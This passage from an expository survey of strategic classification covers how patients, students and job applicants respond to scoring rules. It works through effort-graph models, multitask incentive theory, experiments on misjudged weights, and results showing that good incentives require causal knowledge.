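These results all follow from the condition M − zS ≥ α. S is proportional to σ, so σ and δ affect the patient's choice only through the product zσ. Less certainty and more caution both raise zσ, so they change how the patient divides effort in the same way. At δ = 0.5, z is zero, so σ has no effect. β does not depend on the gap because a patient with twice the gap doubles every effort.

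The same condition gives the size of the effect. The next table shows it for the diabetes rule with σ = 0.5, p = 2, equal costs and a gap of 0.1, for a patient who never makes a feature worse on purpose.

| Chance of passing she wants | β | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

At 50% she behaves like an informed patient. At 95% she takes medication and does almost nothing else, and her cost is about nine times as high. When costs are linear and equal, she takes only the medication with or without uncertainty, so β cannot fall.

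The general formula of Efthymiou and colleagues also permits negative effort, which gives an odd result near the limit of feasibility. For every unit of diabetes medication, the least-effort plan has the patient directly worsen her blood lipids by 0.32 units and her blood pressure by 0.29, and drink more. These changes cancel the side effects of diet and exercise on the markers she expects not to count. β ends at 0.33 instead of 0, partly because it doesn't depend on the direction of effort, so the extra drinking counts as work on a desirable feature.

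No patient would do this, and the reason she would in the model is also a reason to doubt the result about habits. In the model, a marker's weight follows a normal distribution with mean 0, so it is as likely to be negative as positive. Diet is therefore risky, because the doctor might mark the patient down for better blood pressure. A real patient is more likely to wonder whether blood pressure counts at all, and if no weight can be negative, improving an extra marker can only help her.

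Uncertainty about the classifier can give a patient a reason to change her diet. Suppose she knows that the doctor scores exactly one of the four markers but not which one. Each unit of better diet improves every marker by at least 0.84, so 1.19α units are certain to close the gap. To be certain with medication, she has to treat all four markers by α each, at a cost of 2α with p = 2 and 4α under linear cost.

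Normal beliefs do little harm either if she expects equal weights on all four markers. Diet moves them almost equally, which is the safest way to gain points under such a rule. With p = 2 and equal costs, β then falls only from 0.93 to 0.91, even at the limit of feasibility. The loss of effort on habits in the simulations thus depends on assuming that the patient expects only one marker to count and thinks the others might count against her.

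### People who can see the weights and still misjudge them

These patients are unsure about the classifier, but they respond optimally given what they believe about it. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested whether people respond well even to a rule they can see. They recruited 100 people through the survey platform Prolific, with quotas to match the United States on education and gender, and paid them $16 an hour.

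Participants advised a family member who was applying to college and had ten hours to prepare. An AI system would predict whether the college would admit the applicant, and a bar chart showed the true weight of each feature. Ebrahimi and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions. Two versions had two features, a résumé and a cover letter, and the other two added an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The weights were either similar or clearly unequal.

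Each of the first four hours on a feature raised it by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1. This is a stepwise form of convex cost, so it is usually best to divide the time between features. With two unequal features, the best split was eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter. With four features, it was eight hours on the interview, two on the résumé and cover letter, and none on LinkedIn.

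| Version | Best answer | All time on one feature | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four features, similar weights | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 1 | 1 | 22 |

When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 participants found a best answer, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights were unequal. Participants with two unequally weighted features spent, on average, 2.13 hours too few on the more important one and 2.13 hours too many on the other. Those with four unequally weighted features spent 4.11 hours too few on the most important one and 1.76 hours too many on the least important. Of these 24 participants, 18 put time into LinkedIn, where any time was wasted.

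Ebrahimi and colleagues read this as people underrating the most important feature and overrating the least important. They describe the error with economist Drazen Prelec's curve for how people misjudge probabilities, p(x) = exp(−(−ln x)^γ). There is no error at γ = 1, and the error grows as γ falls. They estimate that γ was at most 0.64 for participants with two unequal features and at most 0.55 for those with four. At 0.64, someone treats weights of 0.8 and 0.2 as if they were about 0.68 and 0.32.

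But people who like to divide their time evenly would give similar answers. Participants gave the most important feature an average of 5.87 hours when there were two features and 3.89 when there were four. Both averages are closer to an even split (5 and 2.5 hours) than to the best answer of 8. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have wanted to leave any feature untouched. They also found that participants with similar weights who answered badly all gave too much time to the résumé, which started with a lower score than the cover letter, and misjudged weights cannot explain this pattern.

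If patients misjudge weights in this way, the effect on their habits is small. For example, when a doctor gives 80% of the weight to blood pressure and 20% to lipids, a patient with γ = 0.64, p = 2 and equal costs treats the rule as more evenly balanced than it is, and β rises from 0.88 to 0.89.

A patient who misjudges the causal graph could make much larger mistakes, but the study did not test this. Participants had no upstream feature to find, because an hour spent on the interview improved only the interview. The patient has to know that diet affects her blood sugar, and pupils or health workers paid for results may not know what produces them.

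The principal may also lose from such mistakes. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a firm sometimes benefits when applicants are bad at gaming its rule. But in their model, some applicants stop short of the threshold because they misread the weights. If more of these are qualified than unqualified, the firm rejects people it wanted and does worse than it would with applicants who understood the rule. In one of their numerical examples, this happens even though the firm knows about the mistakes and adjusts its rule.

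### Groups that learn from different people

Patients may also learn about a rule from other patients. Bechavod, Podimata, Wu and Ziani introduced a model of this in 2022, and Efthymiou and colleagues use it in their later work on fairness. Each agent sees the features and scores of earlier people from her own group and fits a linear rule to them. If several rules fit equally well, she picks the one with the smallest weights, which Efthymiou and colleagues interpret as caution.

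Suppose the doctor scores only lipids, but in one group lipids and blood pressure always rise and fall together. Its members cannot tell which marker counts, and the smallest weights that fit are one half on each. In another group the two markers vary separately, so its members learn the true rule. In general, an agent learns the part of the rule along the directions in which her group varies, and nothing about the rest. According to Efthymiou and colleagues, the 2022 work found that when groups differ in certain ways, a principal's best rule can lead people to make changes that worsen their true outcomes.

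The groups can also differ in how hard they find it to work on each feature. The outside stakeholder who scores the features for desirability also compares the groups. In one version, the stakeholder multiplies each group's effort on a feature by that feature's score, takes the absolute difference between the groups, and adds up these differences over all features. The principal sets a limit on this total and looks for the best rule within it.

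Such a limit can reduce effort in both groups. Suppose exercise contributes 0.8 to the score, and its cost is 1 for one group and 2 for the other. Effort in this model is contribution divided by cost, so the groups put in 0.8 and 0.4. To reduce the difference to 0.1, the principal has to cut the contribution to 0.2, so the groups put in 0.2 and 0.1. To remove the difference, the principal has to cut the contribution to 0, which leaves neither group an incentive to exercise.

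A stakeholder might instead object only when the privileged group has the stronger incentive. The set of acceptable rules is then usually non-convex, and Efthymiou and colleagues replace it with a convex subset. This keeps the fairness guarantee but may exclude the best rule, and they prove limits on how much the principal can lose.

Experiments on the trade-off used Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income. They split people by age at 35, by whether they came from a Western country, and by whether they had at least a high-school education. The desirable features were education, occupation and class of work. In each split, every group could learn about five of eight possible directions, and in some runs one group needed twice as much effort as the other to change its features.

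Equalising desirable effort reduced accuracy the most in the education split, where accuracy also recovered most slowly as the limit loosened. The education groups differ in the features that the stakeholder wants people to improve, and those features also predict income well. A principal who wants equal effort therefore has to move weight away from some of the best predictors. When costs differed, the age and country splits also lost accuracy under the strictest limits but recovered much sooner.

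These numbers illustrate the model more than they measure anything about workers. Efthymiou and colleagues drew the strengths of the arrows at random. They define accuracy loss as the squared distance between the principal's weights and the true ones, so it does not count wrong predictions. With equal costs on all eight features, people in the model can even put effort into changing their age and sex.

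Efthymiou and colleagues repeated the exercise with credit-card clients in Taiwan, splitting them by age, education and marital status. The desirable features were payment history, bill payments and education. Accuracy recovered quickly in all three splits. The age split was closely aligned with the desirable features, and in the Adult data such alignment had gone with a lasting loss. They attribute the quick recovery in the age split to the large overlap between what younger and older clients could learn, which they put at 0.93, where 1 means identical. With that much overlap, a principal can put weight on features that both groups understand.

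The overlap was about 0.80 for education and marital status, which is the lowest value the set-up allows. Each group learns about five of the six directions, so any two groups share at least four of their five. The Taiwan data therefore cannot show how much is lost with equal effort when two groups have learned very different things about the rule.

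## A course grade that cannot see whether students study

A teacher who marks a test and some homework sees only the scores, not what students did to raise them, whereas the doctor in the heart example could see the markers that patients treated directly. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a student can study, which improves both scores, or she can cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. All three affect the grade but the teacher can't observe any of them, so the teacher has to weight the two scores in a way that makes studying the student's best option.

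The student has a fixed amount of effort, say ten hours a week, and wants the highest grade she can get. A fixed budget leads to the same behaviour as a constant cost per hour, so, like the patient with linear costs, she puts all her time into the activity with the highest contribution.

### Weights that make studying pay

Kleinberg and Raghavan draw the options as an effort graph, with activities on one side, scores on the other, and a number on each arrow for the points that a unit of effort brings. One of their examples has these numbers:

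| One hour of | Test | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

Suppose scores rise in proportion to effort, and the test has weight w and the homework 1 − w. An hour of cheating then adds 3w to the grade, an hour of copying adds 3(1 − w), and an hour of studying adds 2 whatever the weights are. Studying raises the grade most if both weights are below 2/3, and ties with cheating or copying if one weight is exactly 2/3.

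Studying is the student's better choice because it raises both scores, even though it is the slower way to raise either one. Diet beat medication for the same reason when the doctor scored all four markers. If the teacher gives the test 80% of the weight, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 to the course grade, and the student stops studying. Review platforms such as Yelp face a similar choice about how to weight their measures. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in at its address. Each trick raises only one measure, while better food raises both.

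The right weights can look odd when one kind of cheating is much easier than the other. Suppose an hour of copying adds 6 points to the homework score, while an hour of cheating on the test adds only 2.5 points to the test score. If the teacher drops homework from the grade because students copy it, an hour of cheating on the test raises the grade by 2.5 points and an hour of studying raises it by 2, so students cheat on the test. Studying is the best use of the hour only if homework counts for between 20% and 33% of the grade. Including homework helps, even though it is easy to fake, because studying raises the homework score as well as the test score.

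### When no grade works

Now suppose that studying adds only 1 point per hour to each score, while cheating and copying still add 3 to one score each. With equal weights, cheating and copying each raise the grade by 1.5 points per hour, and studying raises it by 1. Any other weights make either cheating or copying add more than 1.5.

Changing the formula that turns the two scores into a grade doesn't help, because twenty minutes of cheating and twenty minutes of copying produce the same scores as an hour of studying. The student has twenty minutes left, and under any formula that rewards higher scores, she can use them to raise her grade. If the teacher instead punishes suspiciously high scores, the student can produce exactly the scores that studying would have produced and take the rest of the hour off.

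In general, the teacher can get students to study if

(test points from studying ÷ test points from cheating) + (homework points from studying ÷ homework points from copying) ≥ 1

where all the points are per hour. The sum is 4/3 in the first example and 2/3 in this one.

The impossibility depends on the student caring only about her total hours. If each activity had its own convex cost, as in the heart example with p = 2 and equal costs, she would divide her effort in proportion to the contributions. With equal weights, the contributions are 1.5, 1 and 1.5, so a quarter of her effort would go into studying. The teacher still could not get her to only study.

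### The general test

With more activities and scores, Kleinberg and Raghavan replace the sum of ratios with a linear program, a problem of minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. It finds the least effort that can replace one unit of a given activity without lowering any score. They call this number κ. For studying in the first example, with y₁, y₂ and y₃ as the hours of cheating, studying and copying in the replacement, the program is

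minimise y₁ + y₂ + y₃ subject to 3y₁ + 2y₂ ≥ 2 and 2y₂ + 3y₃ ≥ 2

where no y may be negative. A replacement without any studying takes 4/3 hours, which is worse than simply studying for an hour, so κ is 1. It can never be higher, because every activity can replace itself. When studying brings 1 point on each score, κ is 2/3.

If κ is below 1, no monotone rule can get the student to spend any time on the activity. A monotone rule never lowers the grade when scores rise, and at every point, raising at least one of the scores raises the grade. The student can always switch from the activity to its replacement and use the time she saves to raise that score.

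If κ is 1, some weights work. The proof uses the fact that every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual looks for weights that make an hour of studying contribute as much as possible while no activity contributes more than 1 per hour:

maximise 2β₁ + 2β₂ subject to 3β₁ ≤ 1, 3β₂ ≤ 1 and 2β₁ + 2β₂ ≤ 1

where β₁ and β₂ are the weights on the test and the homework. It is easy to see that the dual cannot exceed κ. If a mix of activities totalling κ hours raises every score at least as much as an hour of studying, and no activity contributes more than 1 per hour, then an hour of studying contributes at most κ. Duality adds that some weights reach this limit. When κ is 1, studying contributes 1 under those weights and nothing contributes more. In the example, β₁ = β₂ = 1/4 does it, and doubling both gives the equal weights from before.

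Together, the two results show that if any monotone rule makes an activity worthwhile, some weighted sum does too. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the same for a mix of several activities. An activity counts as worthwhile even if it only ties with another, so at κ = 1 a student may be indifferent. If studying brought 1.5 points on each score, only equal weights would work, and all three activities would tie.

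Scores usually rise more slowly as effort grows, and Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for this. The slowdown does not change κ, because it equally affects every activity that raises a given score, but it does change the weights. Suppose that for a student who spends all her time studying, another hour of any kind raises the homework score by only half as much as the table says. The test's weight then has to be between 20% and 50%, instead of 33% and 67%.

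### Several good activities at once

A teacher may want students to do more than one thing. In the first example, grading only the test could get a student to spend all her time cheating, and grading only the homework could get her to spend it all copying. But no grade would get her to divide her time between the two, because 45 minutes of studying raises both scores as much as half an hour of cheating plus half an hour of copying.

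That helps the teacher when cheating and copying are the bad activities, but sometimes the bad activity is the one that raises both scores. Suppose writing essays and doing lab work each add 3 points to their own score, while learning stock answers adds 2 points to both. The teacher can then get students to write essays or to do lab work, but never both.

Kleinberg and Raghavan use this pattern to prove a hardness result. Imagine dozens of worthwhile activities, some pairs of which share a shortcut like the stock answers. A student will combine a set of activities only if no two of them share one. Finding the largest such set is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard. (Their proof puts the replacement for half a unit of each activity at 2/3 of a unit. It takes 3/4, which is still below 1, so the proof holds.)

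The problem is easy in two cases. If some grade can get students to do all the desired activities together, the teacher can produce any division of time among them and only has to pick the best one. If there are only a few desired activities, a computer can check every combination. A teacher who just wants to keep students away from bad activities only has to find one good activity with κ = 1.

### Jobs with several tasks

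Economists had studied the same conflict in how people are paid. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

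Kleinberg and Raghavan take the student's hours as fixed and ask only where they go. Doubling both weights in their model changes nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how strong the incentive should be. In their teaching example, a school can measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking, and the best bonus per point on the test is

(B₁ − sB₂) / (1 + rσ²k)

Here B₁ is the value to the school of a little more work on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more work on thinking. The number s is how much work on thinking a teacher gives up for each extra unit of work on basic skills. The denominator lowers the bonus when teachers dislike risk (r), scores are noisy (σ²), and the cost of extra work on basic skills rises steeply (k).

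Suppose noise doesn't matter, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 1.5. If each extra hour spent teaching basic skills takes half an hour from teaching thinking, the best bonus is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, a quarter of what the basic skills are worth. If it takes 0.8 hours, the formula gives −0.2. The school would then do best to fine teachers for good results, but if teachers can freely lower scores, its best option is to pay no bonus. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, s is negative and the bonus should be higher than B₁. At s = −0.3, it is 1.45.

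Holmstrom and Milgrom also show when a fixed wage is best, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. In their example, the owner of a house hires a builder to renovate it. The owner can measure whether the work is on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. If the builder cares only about his total hours, he will spend them all on finishing on time when offered any bonus for punctuality. With a fixed wage, he still works the hours he doesn't mind working and divides them as the owner asks.

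The result holds only if people do some good work without a reward. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the agent may have no motive to do so, but many students have some interest in the subject. In the example where no grade can get students to study, a student who would happily study for three hours a week in an ungraded course will spend all her time cheating or copying once the course is graded. The teacher might then do better to leave the course ungraded, although students with no interest in the subject would do nothing.

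Another option is to make the bad activities less rewarding. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can encourage a task either by paying for it or by restricting what competes with it, for example by banning personal calls at work. They expect more such rules where performance is hard to measure. A teacher can supervise the test. In the example where studying brings 1 point on each score, the teacher does not have to stop cheating completely. Cutting its yield from 3 points an hour to 1.5 is enough if the test has two thirds of the weight. If supervision cuts the yield to 1.2, any weight on the test from 67% to 83% works.

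Employers can also split jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employers do best by giving easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A school could have different teachers for basic skills and for thinking, but it can't assign a student's studying and cheating to different people.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from firms that fits their theory. Makers of electronic components tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when each person's sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. But the theory can explain the component makers' choice either by who owns the customers' goodwill or by the employer's power to forbid outside work, and the evidence does not distinguish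 between these explanations.

### What the teacher has to know about the students

To choose the weights, the teacher must know how many points an hour of each activity brings, including the hidden ones. Mistakes matter more when the range of good weights is narrow. If cheating and copying bring 3.5 points an hour instead of 3, the test's weight has to be between 43% and 57%. When cheating and copying are equally productive, equal weights are the safest choice because they work whenever any weights do. They also suit students who respond badly to unequal weights, as most people did in the college-application experiment.

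Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that all students have the same options. Suppose one student has a friend who passes her test answers, so an hour of cheating adds 6 points to her test score, while an hour of copying adds 2 to her homework score. Another student has last year's homework solutions, so he gets 6 points from copying and 2 from cheating. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score for both students. She will study only if the test has at most a third of the weight, and he will study only if it has at least two thirds, so no weighted sum of the two scores gets both of them to study.

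If the grade is instead the lower of the two scores, both students do best by studying, because a trick that raises only one score leaves the grade limited by the other. Adding a tiny weight on the average makes the rule strictly monotone. In *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms*, Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020) extended the classroom model to many agents and worked out how hard it is to compute good rules. According to *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022), they found that nonlinear rules can do more than linear ones when agents differ.

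The agents in the model all start from the same place, and the lower-score rule depends on an assumption like this. A student who begins the course far ahead on the test can raise her grade only through homework, so with the numbers in the table she copies it. Under a weighted sum with scores proportional to effort, her starting point would not affect her choice.

### Assessment over several rounds

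Most courses have more than one test, and what a student learns for one can help with the next. Harris, Heidari and Wu (2021), in *Stateful Strategic Regression*, add this to the classroom example. They keep the numbers for which no single grade gets the student to study, where studying adds 1 point to each score and each trick adds 3. Knowledge carries over to later rounds, but the student has to cheat again in each round to benefit from it. The student wants the highest total over all rounds.

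With equal weights, an hour of cheating adds 1.5 in the current round only, while an hour of studying adds 1 in the current round and 1 in every later round. With two rounds, studying in the first adds 2 in total, so the student studies. Harris and colleagues state the result for three or more rounds, but two are enough to get her to study in the first. In the last round, studying has no later rounds to benefit, so the grade cannot get her to study, just as in the single-round case. She therefore studies in one round out of two, or nine out of ten.

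If she retains only a share Ω of what she learns, studying beats cheating as long as at least 0.5/Ω rounds are still to come. At Ω = 0.1 that is five more rounds. Harris and colleagues conclude that any retention at all is enough if the course lasts long enough. (The general bound they print would allow a single round here, contrary to their own example. The figures above come from the inequality behind it.)

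That conclusion depends on the model of forgetting, in which the student loses part of her knowledge after the first round and keeps the rest forever. If she instead keeps a share γ from each round to the next, an hour of studying adds 1 + γ + γ² + …, which never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Studying can then beat cheating only if γ is above 1/3, however long the course is. Cheating may carry over too. A student can reuse a collection of old test answers every round, and if it keeps its full value, extra rounds don't help the teacher.

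Harris and colleagues prove that weighted sums are still as powerful as other monotone rules over several rounds. Their fast method for finding the best weights relies on the claim that the average of two achievable effort plans is also achievable. The first classroom is a counterexample even with one round, because a grade can lead students to put all their effort into cheating or all of it into copying, but not half into each. The method therefore lacks its claimed guarantee, although the calculations for studying do not depend on that guarantee.

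### Assessment in stages

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a ladder of tests with a higher reward at each level. In every period the agent takes the test for her current level and moves up, moves down or stays. She stays when the classifier's confidence is too low for a decision. A unit of gaming is less burdensome than a unit of improvement but leaves her ability unchanged. She keeps only a share γ of her ability from one period to the next.

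Honest work can still cost less over time, as a rough calculation shows. In one set of their simulations, a unit of gaming costs 0.75, a unit of improvement costs 0.80, and γ is 0.9. An agent with no ability who wants to keep a score of 3 must fake all of it every period, at a cost of 2.25. An agent who already has that ability only has to replace the 0.3 she loses each period, at a cost of 0.24. But acquiring the ability in the first place costs 2.40, and a short-sighted agent may not accept that cost for one promotion.

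Huang and colleagues therefore keep the steps between levels small, so that each promotion is worth the effort. They compare an honest agent, who never games, with one who never improves. Under their conditions, the honest agent spends most of her time near the top level. The agent who never improves loses all her ability over time and stays around the highest level where faking a score from scratch is worth the effort. If the steps are small enough, the honest agent is also better off on average.

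This fails if gaming is far easier than improvement or if the rewards are very large. The ladder also can't go on forever, because a more able agent loses more ability in each period, and eventually the next promotion isn't worth the effort of replacing the lost ability. A mixture of honest work and gaming can be worse for the principal than gaming alone. In simulations with ten levels, agents who improved only occasionally reached more levels at which they could cheat, and the classifiers became less accurate.

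Both agents in the comparison look only one period ahead, and each is limited to one kind of effort. A short-sighted agent free to choose would always game, since gaming takes less effort for the same score today. Huang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to search for the best long-run plan when both kinds of effort are allowed. The plan it found could include more improvement than gaming even though improvement took more effort, especially when the steps were small. The ladder thus works for students who plan several tests ahead, but those who think only about the next test will still cheat.

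## A hiring filter that rewards a sign of skill rather than its cause

The teacher in the last example knew which activities taught students something, but an employer may not know which activities make applicants better at the job. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that filters applicants partly by their open-source work, meaning code written for public projects that anyone may use and change. Suppose the company's records show that people with more open-source work are better engineers. Applicants who learn about the filter may polish their résumés or write more public code. Does writing the extra code make them better engineers?

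Whether a hiring filter for open-source work makes applicants more skilled depends on why skill and open-source work went together. Writing public code may teach people to program, in which case an applicant who writes more of it to pass the filter becomes more skilled. Or good engineers may be more likely to join open-source projects, in which case the applicant only has more code to show.

### Improvement as an average effect

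Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier f brings about as

I(f) = E[Y after agents respond to f] − E[Y before]

where Y is the true outcome, here engineering skill, and E is the average over all applicants. If I(f) is positive, the classifier incentivizes improvement. Otherwise, it incentivizes gaming.

This definition applies to the rule as a whole, not to each person's response. Suppose a filter leads 10 applicants out of 100 to gain 5 points of skill, while the other 90 pad their records and learn nothing. The average gain is 0.5, so the rule counts as improvement. If padding also takes time away from real work and those 90 each lose a point of skill, the average change is −0.4, and the rule counts as gaming. Even a rule that nobody responds to counts as gaming, because the average change is 0. Miller and colleagues also define improvement for applicants with a given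 set of features, which can separate some of these cases.

The first term in the formula is the counterfactual skill an applicant would have if she changed her features, given the features she started with. Someone who has produced a lot of good code with little practice is probably talented, and the calculation keeps that talent fixed while her practice changes. Miller and colleagues compare the classifier to a medical treatment, with improvement as its average effect on the people who receive it. In these terms, improvement is hard to measure because every applicant faces the filter, so there is no untreated group.

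### A filter that uses only the sign

In Miller and colleagues' example of a non-causal rule that still brings improvement, a feature X causes skill Y, and skill causes a sign Z. We can think of X as practice and Z as open-source work:

- practice = U₁
- skill = practice + U₂
- open-source work = skill + U₃

The three U's are independent background factors, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The applicant's score rises one for one with her open-source work, and practice has no weight. She can change her practice by a and her open-source work by b, at a cost of

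½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²)

C₁₁ and C₂₂ determine how hard each change is by itself, and C₁₂ determines how making one change affects how hard the other is. The example sets C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² to 1 to fix the scale.

The applicant maximises b minus the cost. At the best choice, a small further change in either feature gains her nothing, which gives two equations:

C₁₁a + C₁₂b = 0 and C₁₂a + C₂₂b = 1

The solution is a = −C₁₂ and b = C₁₁. Skill changes by the same amount as practice, so I(f) = −C₁₂. The filter therefore brings improvement whenever C₁₂ is negative, even though the only feature it uses has no effect on skill.

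A negative C₁₂ means that the applicant can raise her open-source work at a lower cost if she also practises a little more. Take C₁₁ = 2, C₁₂ = −1 and C₂₂ = 1. Raising open-source work by 2 units costs 2 without any practice, but 1 with one more unit of practice.

The table compares this case with two others. The last column gives the change in skill an employer would predict from past records, in which each additional unit of open-source work is associated with 2/3 of a unit more skill.

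| C₁₁, C₁₂, C₂₂ | Change in practice | Change in open-source work | Change in skill | Predicted change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2, 1, 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1.33 |

In the last row, applicants take time and energy from practice to write public code, and they become worse engineers. Their open-source work rises exactly as much as in the first row, so an employer who looked only at the filter's scores could not tell the two cases apart. The prediction is too high in all three cases.

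### The same condition from a causal graph

Miller and colleagues take the cost matrix as given rather than deriving it from the causal graph. They call a negative C₁₂ a complementarity, a term they borrow from Holmstrom and Milgrom. A few lines of algebra show that an arrow from practice to open-source work produces a negative C₁₂.

Suppose each unit of practice raises open-source work by w. The applicant puts effort e₁ into practice and e₂ directly into open-source work, and each effort costs half its square. Her features then change by

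a = e₁ and b = we₁ + e₂

We can rewrite the second equation as e₂ = b − wa. The cost of a given change in features is therefore

½a² + ½(b − wa)² = ½((1 + w²)a² − 2wab + b²)

This is the cost function from the example, with C₁₁ = 1 + w², C₁₂ = −w and C₂₂ = 1. Then C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1 + w² − w² = 1, as the example requires, so the earlier solution applies. Practice changes by w and open-source work by 1 + w².

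The contribution matrix gives the same answer. A unit of effort on practice contributes w to the score, and a unit of direct effort on open-source work contributes 1. With these costs, effort on each feature equals its contribution, so e₁ = w and e₂ = 1. Practice rises by w, and open-source work rises by 1 directly and by w² through practice. In this two-feature case, the complementarity in the costs is the causal effect of practice, expressed through the cost of changing features instead of the cost of effort.

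In the example's equations, practice raises skill one for one, and skill raises open-source work one for one, so w = 1. Separate effort costs of this kind then give the first row of the table. With that arrow in place, the other two rows are possible only if doing more of one kind of effort makes the other harder.

To see how much competition is too much, add a term ke₁e₂ to the cost, with k between 0 and 1. The change in practice becomes

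(w − k) / (1 − k²)

which is positive only if w is greater than k. If w is 0.5 and k is 0.2, practice rises by 0.31. If k is 0.7, it falls by 0.39. An employer can therefore know that practice leads to more open-source work and still discourage practice by rewarding open-source work, because applicants are short of time.

You can't tell from the cost matrix which feature causes the other. The first row of the table also fits a world in which each unit of open-source work adds 0.5 units of practice, because writing public code is a way of practising. If direct effort e₁ on practice costs e₁² and direct effort e₂ on open-source work costs ¼e₂², changing the features costs the same as before. The applicant again raises her practice by 1 and her open-source work by 2, but now she puts all her effort into open-source work and gets the practice as a by-product.

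All of this relies on convex costs. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that with linear costs and a single round, no classifier can bring about improvement if a unit of improvement costs more than a unit of gaming. This limit loosens when people keep part of what they learn and care about later rounds. If they retain a share γ of an improvement from one round to the next and value the next round at β times the current one, the effective cost of improvement falls to 1 − βγ times its original level. If both are 0.9, improvement is ruled out only when it costs more than about 5.3 times as much as gaming.

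### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Suppose now that open-source work is the only thing applicants can change, and the company wants to know whether rewarding it will make them better engineers. In its records, skill and open-source work are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Two models fit:

- open-source work = 0.6 × skill + noise
- skill = 0.6 × open-source work + noise

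Both models produce the same distribution of records, so they would fit equally well no matter how many engineers the company had on file. But if applicants respond to the filter by doing one more unit of open-source work, their skill stays the same under the first model and rises by 0.6 under the second.

Miller and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Their "good incentives problem" is to take the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, together with the agents' costs, and either return a classifier with I(f) above 0 or report that none exists. Anyone who had a procedure that always solved this problem, and who knew which pairs of variables in a causal graph have an arrow between them, could find the direction of every arrow by running the procedure once for each pair.

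The proof constructs an incentive problem for each pair. For skill and open-source work, we name skill as the outcome and choose costs so that agents can change their open-source work for free but would lose by changing anything else. If the arrow runs from skill to open-source work, changing open-source work cannot affect skill, because an indirect path back to skill would create a loop, which the model rules out. No classifier can then improve skill, so the procedure has to report failure.

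If the arrow runs the other way, from open-source work to skill, some change in open-source work raises skill on average, and a classifier can reward that change. The best change may depend on an applicant's original record, which is no longer visible once she has changed it. The proof therefore adds a copy of that record that she has no reason to alter. The classifier uses the copy to set her a target and accepts her only if she meets it, which she does because the change takes no effort. Since a classifier that brings improvement exists, the procedure has to return one, and we can infer the arrow's direction from its answer.

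Under the two models above, the procedure would receive the same input but would have to give different answers. No procedure can do that, so the company needs information that is not in its records.

The theorem assumes that if one feature causes another, some change in the first raises the second on average. Miller and colleagues show that this holds in a wide class of models where noise is added to the effects of the causes, but it can fail in other models. Suppose open-source work helps half of all engineers and harms the other half by the same amount, and nothing on file distinguishes the two groups. No rule based on open-source work can then raise average skill, so the procedure would report failure even though open-source work does affect skill.

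Several earlier models avoid the question by assuming that a change has zero cost unless it raises the true outcome, in which case the cost grows with the size of the improvement. To write down such a cost for open-source work, a modeler must already know whether the work teaches anything, and Miller and colleagues prove that the direction of the causal arrows can be worked out from these cost functions. The assumption also gives pure gaming a cost of zero, whereas in the example with practice and open-source work, padding a record takes effort even though it teaches nothing.

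### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about missing information, while the NP-hardness result of Hardt and colleagues is about computing time. In the published version, Miller and colleagues stress that their results are "not hardness or impossibility results per se". The obstacle is that observational data, collected without experimenting on people, generally cannot show which of two variables causes the other.

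The company could run an experiment to find out whether open-source work improves skill, which is the one causal link it cares about. It could pay a random half of its new engineers to spend a day a week on open-source projects, then test everyone's skill after a year. It could also learn from how people respond when it changes its hiring rule, as *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) proposes.

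The theorem also concerns a procedure that is right every time, including when the correct answer is that no good classifier exists, and the proof tests it on artificial costs that no employer would face. A company with a single filter may get improvement by luck, as in the first row of the table, where an employer who had never thought about causes would still end up with better engineers. So the theorem shows that a company must understand the causes to be sure of succeeding, not that it must understand them to succeed at all. Miller and colleagues' conclusion that incentive design without causal understanding is unlikely to succeed also relies on the many incentive schemes that have failed in practice.

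Other researchers avoid the problem by assuming part of the answer. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the teacher already knows which activities are worthwhile. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) assume that the link between features and outcome in past data still holds after people adapt. Under this assumption, an applicant who raises her open-source work to a certain level is as likely to be a good engineer as someone who was already at that level.

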